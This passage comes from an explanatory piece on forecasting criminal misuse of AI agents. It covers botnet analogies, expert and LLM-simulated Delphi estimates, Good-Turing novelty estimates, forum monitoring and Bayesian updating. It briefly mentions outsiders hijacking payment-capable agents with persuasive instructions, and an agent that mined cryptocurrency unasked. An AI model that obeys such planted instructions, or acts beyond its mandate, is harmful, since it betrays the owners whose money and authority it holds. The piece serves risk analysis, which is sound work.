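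Criminals also tend to adopt technology slowly. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They found that criminals had mostly added AI to schemes that were already automated and earned little per victim, such as manipulating search results and running social media bots. Some also used it in romance scams. Most used ordinary commercial AI products. Skilled people used these for routine programming, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful. Earlier research they cite found that the criminal underground rarely invents technology and is better at adapting mature products.

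Hughes and colleagues use a six-part model by Anderson and colleagues to explain how a criminal use of technology grows. It needs enabling conditions, people who can get past the barriers to entry, and a way to scale up. Bottlenecks, defenders' responses, and eventually a shortage of victims or other resources can then limit its growth. For theft through agents that can make payments, the conditions exist and the barriers look low, since an outsider may need only to write persuasive instructions. But nobody has shown how to scale it up. AIxbt was one agent with one wallet, and owners can cap what an agent spends.

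The study's evidence is less complete for forecasting hijacked agents, because it covers criminals who adopt AI tools rather than criminals who take over other people's agents, and it leaves out organised crime groups and states. Its picture of beginners may also be out of date, since in the spring of 2026 "bandcampro" was running a small botnet in which an agent did most of the technical work.

The main argument against comparing agents to infected PCs is that an agent has permission to act for someone. An agent's model budget resembles a PC's computing power, but a PC gives an attacker that permission only through its owner's stolen accounts. A dishonest employee or a hijacked business account might be a better comparison for this permission.

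Agents could also make repurposing faster or slower, because new uses are easier to try but a few model companies can cut off many abusers at once. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that models' safeguards were already limiting new harms, so a way of repurposing agents might appear often without becoming established.

Building the business also wasn't the main cause of the lags. Putman and colleagues concluded that someone could set up a profitable botnet business within days by buying ready-made malware and paying others to spread it. If the lags came from finding buyers and ways to collect payment, faster programming won't shorten them much. Putman and colleagues also found that attacks for hire earned the least of the four businesses they studied but lasted the longest, so low income alone is a poor reason to expect a way of making money to disappear.

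Botnets are therefore a fair reference class for the resale of model budgets and bulk access to agents, but a weak one for the misuse of an agent's authority, including its authority to make payments. Forecasters can still start from the 20% for such misuse, but they should revise it more readily as new evidence appears.

### Asking experts

When the record can't supply a number, a forecaster can ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published the most detailed recent attempt. They worked in six steps:

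1. They chose nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.
2. They split each into the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They got the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of the attack.
3. They estimated these factors for a world in which AI gave criminals no real help, using police, company and press reports.
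4. They chose two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as measures of how capable an AI system is.
5. They asked how each factor would change if criminals had AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. They combined the answers by drawing random values from each expert's range many times, which gives a spread of possible totals.

The estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, before any help from AI, show how the method works.

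| Factor | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | | 6.4% | |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's cost of recovery | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The best estimates imply 10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million in damage each, they would cause about $102 million in damage in total. Criminals would receive only the ransoms, about $21 million. A forecaster who judged the scheme's appeal to criminals by the total damage would overstate its income nearly fivefold.

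The figure of ten groups shows how uncertain such inputs can be. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers and assumed that roughly a third were large enough. They then assumed that 40% of these groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of the groups still in the count both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw.

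Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited estimated the effect of AI on this scenario. For each factor, they gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons at an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning.

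The other eight scenarios had no human estimates of AI's effect. Instead, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated estimates in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all for amateur phishing. The estimates fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who said that AI tools could hinder criminals and often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

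The human panel was a convenience sample, and its members disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate of a value for AI-assisted crime was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans sometimes predicted an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Neither set of tasks tests whether AI can deceive people, and the model leaves out any improvement in defences.

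The method's largest gap for this purpose is that it needs an existing crime. If nobody yet uses hijacked agents in a particular way, the numbers of groups and attempts are both zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new threats need a different approach.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran the ransomware study with panels of five simulated experts. Fritz had also worked on the original, so this wasn't an independent check. The simulated experts estimated a much lower ransom payment than the humans had. Their instructions said that 30% of victims paid, and that those who did paid $550,000 on average. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000 per attack. The question was meant to ask for the payment from a victim who paid.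 After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the prompt, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

A question about money therefore has to specify whose money it counts and what the amount covers. The sample question includes "in total" so that nobody reads $10,000 as the minimum for each theft.

Lorenz and Fritz also found that changing the underlying model shifted the estimates more than changing the invented expert. After discussion, estimates from different experts simulated by the same model differed by 0.5 percentage points, while estimates from the same expert simulated by two different models differed by 4.4. Someone who wants varied opinions should consult different models, and shouldn't take close agreement within one panel as a sign of certainty. The panels differed most from one another, and from the human experts, on counts and distant dates.

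That suggests asking experts for conditional probabilities and taking counts from records where possible. For the sample question, an expert might put the chance that at least three groups try at 80%, the chance that three then succeed and keep $10,000 at 30%, and the chance that someone documents it in time at 60%. Multiplying these gives about 14%, which is lower than the 20% from the record, so the forecaster should look again at the 30%, which depends on how easily thieves can collect the money.

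### Leaving room for paths nobody has listed

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new while they were working on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War:

chance that the next observation is a new type = types seen exactly once ÷ all observations

Suppose someone draws ten balls from an urn and gets five red, three blue, one green and one yellow. Two of the ten draws were colours seen only once, so the chance that the next ball is a new colour is about 2 in 10. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

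By October 2026, security companies and researchers had described 17 cases of repurposed AI services and agents, which can be used to estimate how likely new kinds of repurposing are. Five kinds appeared at least twice. The two that appeared once were a botnet that collected credentials from AI servers and an agent that mined cryptocurrency unasked. The chance that the next reported case will be a new kind is therefore about 2 in 17, or 12%. The chance that at least one of the next ten will be new is 1 − (15/17)¹⁰, or about 71%.

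These numbers depend heavily on how the cases are sorted. Four involve attackers working through their own agents, for purposes as different as telephone fraud and fake wallet apps. Treating each of the four as a separate kind would raise the estimate to 6 in 17, or 35%. Counting the credential collector as a supplier of stolen model access would instead lower the estimate to 1 in 17, or 6%.

The formula also assumes that each observation is drawn independently from an unchanging mix of schemes. Criminals copy one another, so a successful scheme produces many similar cases. Security companies prefer to publish new schemes, which inflates the number seen only once. Each new permission for agents also makes new kinds of scheme possible, and we can't estimate from past cases how many there will be.

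Most new kinds of case won't become established paths. For the few that do, the record of old forecasts is a better guide. Nobody had named six of the 12 established paths in time. A forecaster listing candidates for the next established path should leave perhaps a third of the probability for "something else". This is less than the half that the old forecasts missed because it assumes that a search starting from assets and buyers does somewhat better than the old lists did.

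### What criminals discuss on forums

Forecasters can look for early warnings in places where criminals exchange advice. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 and sorted the communities into six stages of fraud: technical capability, acquiring stolen data, sharing techniques, forging identities, carrying out the fraud (execution), and laundering and cashing out (extraction).

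Sundriyal and colleagues searched for 32 AI-related expressions and found 1,102 posts and comments containing at least one, 62% of them in the hacking community. Mentions across the forum rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 29.1 a month afterwards. The first mention came 18 months after the release in the execution community (May 2024) and 27 months after it in the extraction community (February 2025).

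Those delays rest on only three mentions in the execution community and five in the extraction community. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, all three would come after the eighteenth month about 15% of the time, so the 18-month delay could easily be chance. The chance of all five extraction mentions coming after the 27th month is about 0.2%, so the delay for cashing out is harder to dismiss as chance. Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because several mentions may belong to one conversation.

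Mentions of AI were also rarer in these communities than their small size would explain. If their members had mentioned it as often as people in the communities that share fraud techniques, the execution community would have had about 11 mentions and the extraction community about 19. But Dread hosts discussions but not sales, and people who make a living from fraud may not discuss their tools there.

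Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that new capabilities will appear in the hacking and technique communities long before they reach the later stages, if they ever do. The hacking community is therefore useful for spotting ideas, though most of them will probably never be put into practice. Questions about how to collect the proceeds of a new scheme are rarer and more informative. The researchers expect that if AI becomes important in the forum's day-to-day fraud, it will show up first in the laundering community, where posts get the most replies.

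Forecasters can focus on a small share of accounts, because the 8.8% that were active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the material. Only 89 accounts covered all three later stages and at least one earlier one. If one of those accounts began discussing hijacked agents, that would be a stronger sign than many mentions by people who visited once.

### Prices, decoys and companies' reports

Other signs come from people who sell access, people who watch for attacks and companies that run the models.

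| Sign | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forum discussions | Ideas, and problems with collecting money | People discuss schemes they never try |
| Black-market prices | That a seller expects buyers | Asking prices don't prove sales, and the seller may be a fraud |
| Decoy servers | Which assets attackers look for | They record attempts and seldom income |
| AI companies' threat reports | Misuse of real accounts, and sometimes who is behind it | Companies choose what to publish, and can't see models that criminals run themselves |

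Prices are best suited to showing whether a path exists, because a price is attached to a specific asset that someone is expected to pay for. For agents, the sign to watch for is an advertisement offering access to other people's agents by the thousand, as pay-per-install services did with infected PCs. A change in price is harder to interpret. Stolen model access could become cheaper because thieves had found more of it, buyers had lost interest or the models themselves had become cheaper.

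Decoys produce evidence quickly, since attackers often find an exposed service within days. But attackers can learn to avoid them; QiAnXin XLab found that the operators of NadMesh used an automatic blacklist of suspected decoys. If a decoy stops attracting attacks, attackers may have recognised it.

Reports from model companies, such as Microsoft's account of stolen keys, come out more slowly because a company may wait until it has closed the accounts or gone to court. For the sample question, a payment company's records would be even better because they could show whether the thief kept the money.

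### One revision and one score

Suppose a shop now advertises access to other people's agents that can make payments. Before looking for this evidence, the forecaster needs to have estimated the chance that such an advertisement would appear within six months if the answer to the sample question will be yes, and the chance if it will be no. Suppose the estimates are 60% and 15%. Both are judgements, because no data settles them.

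Bayes' rule combines them with the starting probability of 20%:

new probability = (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%

If false advertisements are common and the 15% should be 30%, the result is 33%. Much of the work in revising a forecast is therefore estimating how often the sign appears when the forecast event doesn't happen.

If six months pass with no advertisement, the probability falls from 20% to (0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.85), or about 11%. If a forecaster raises a probability after every alarming report but never lowers it in quiet months, the forecast will drift upwards for no good reason. A second article about the same shop should hardly change the forecast, because it adds little new evidence.

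Once the question is settled, the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If three groups earn the money, the revised forecast of 50% scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, while staying at 20% would have scored 0.64. If they don't, the revised forecast still scores 0.25, but staying at 20% would have scored 0.04.

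The revision could therefore make the score worse even if it was the right response to the evidence. If 50% was correct, staying at 20% would have scored 0.34 on average, against 0.25 for the revision. One result can't show which forecaster was better, and few questions about new criminal businesses settle quickly. Forecasters can learn faster by adding questions with nearer deadlines, such as whether anyone will advertise access to hijacked agents by the middle of 2027.
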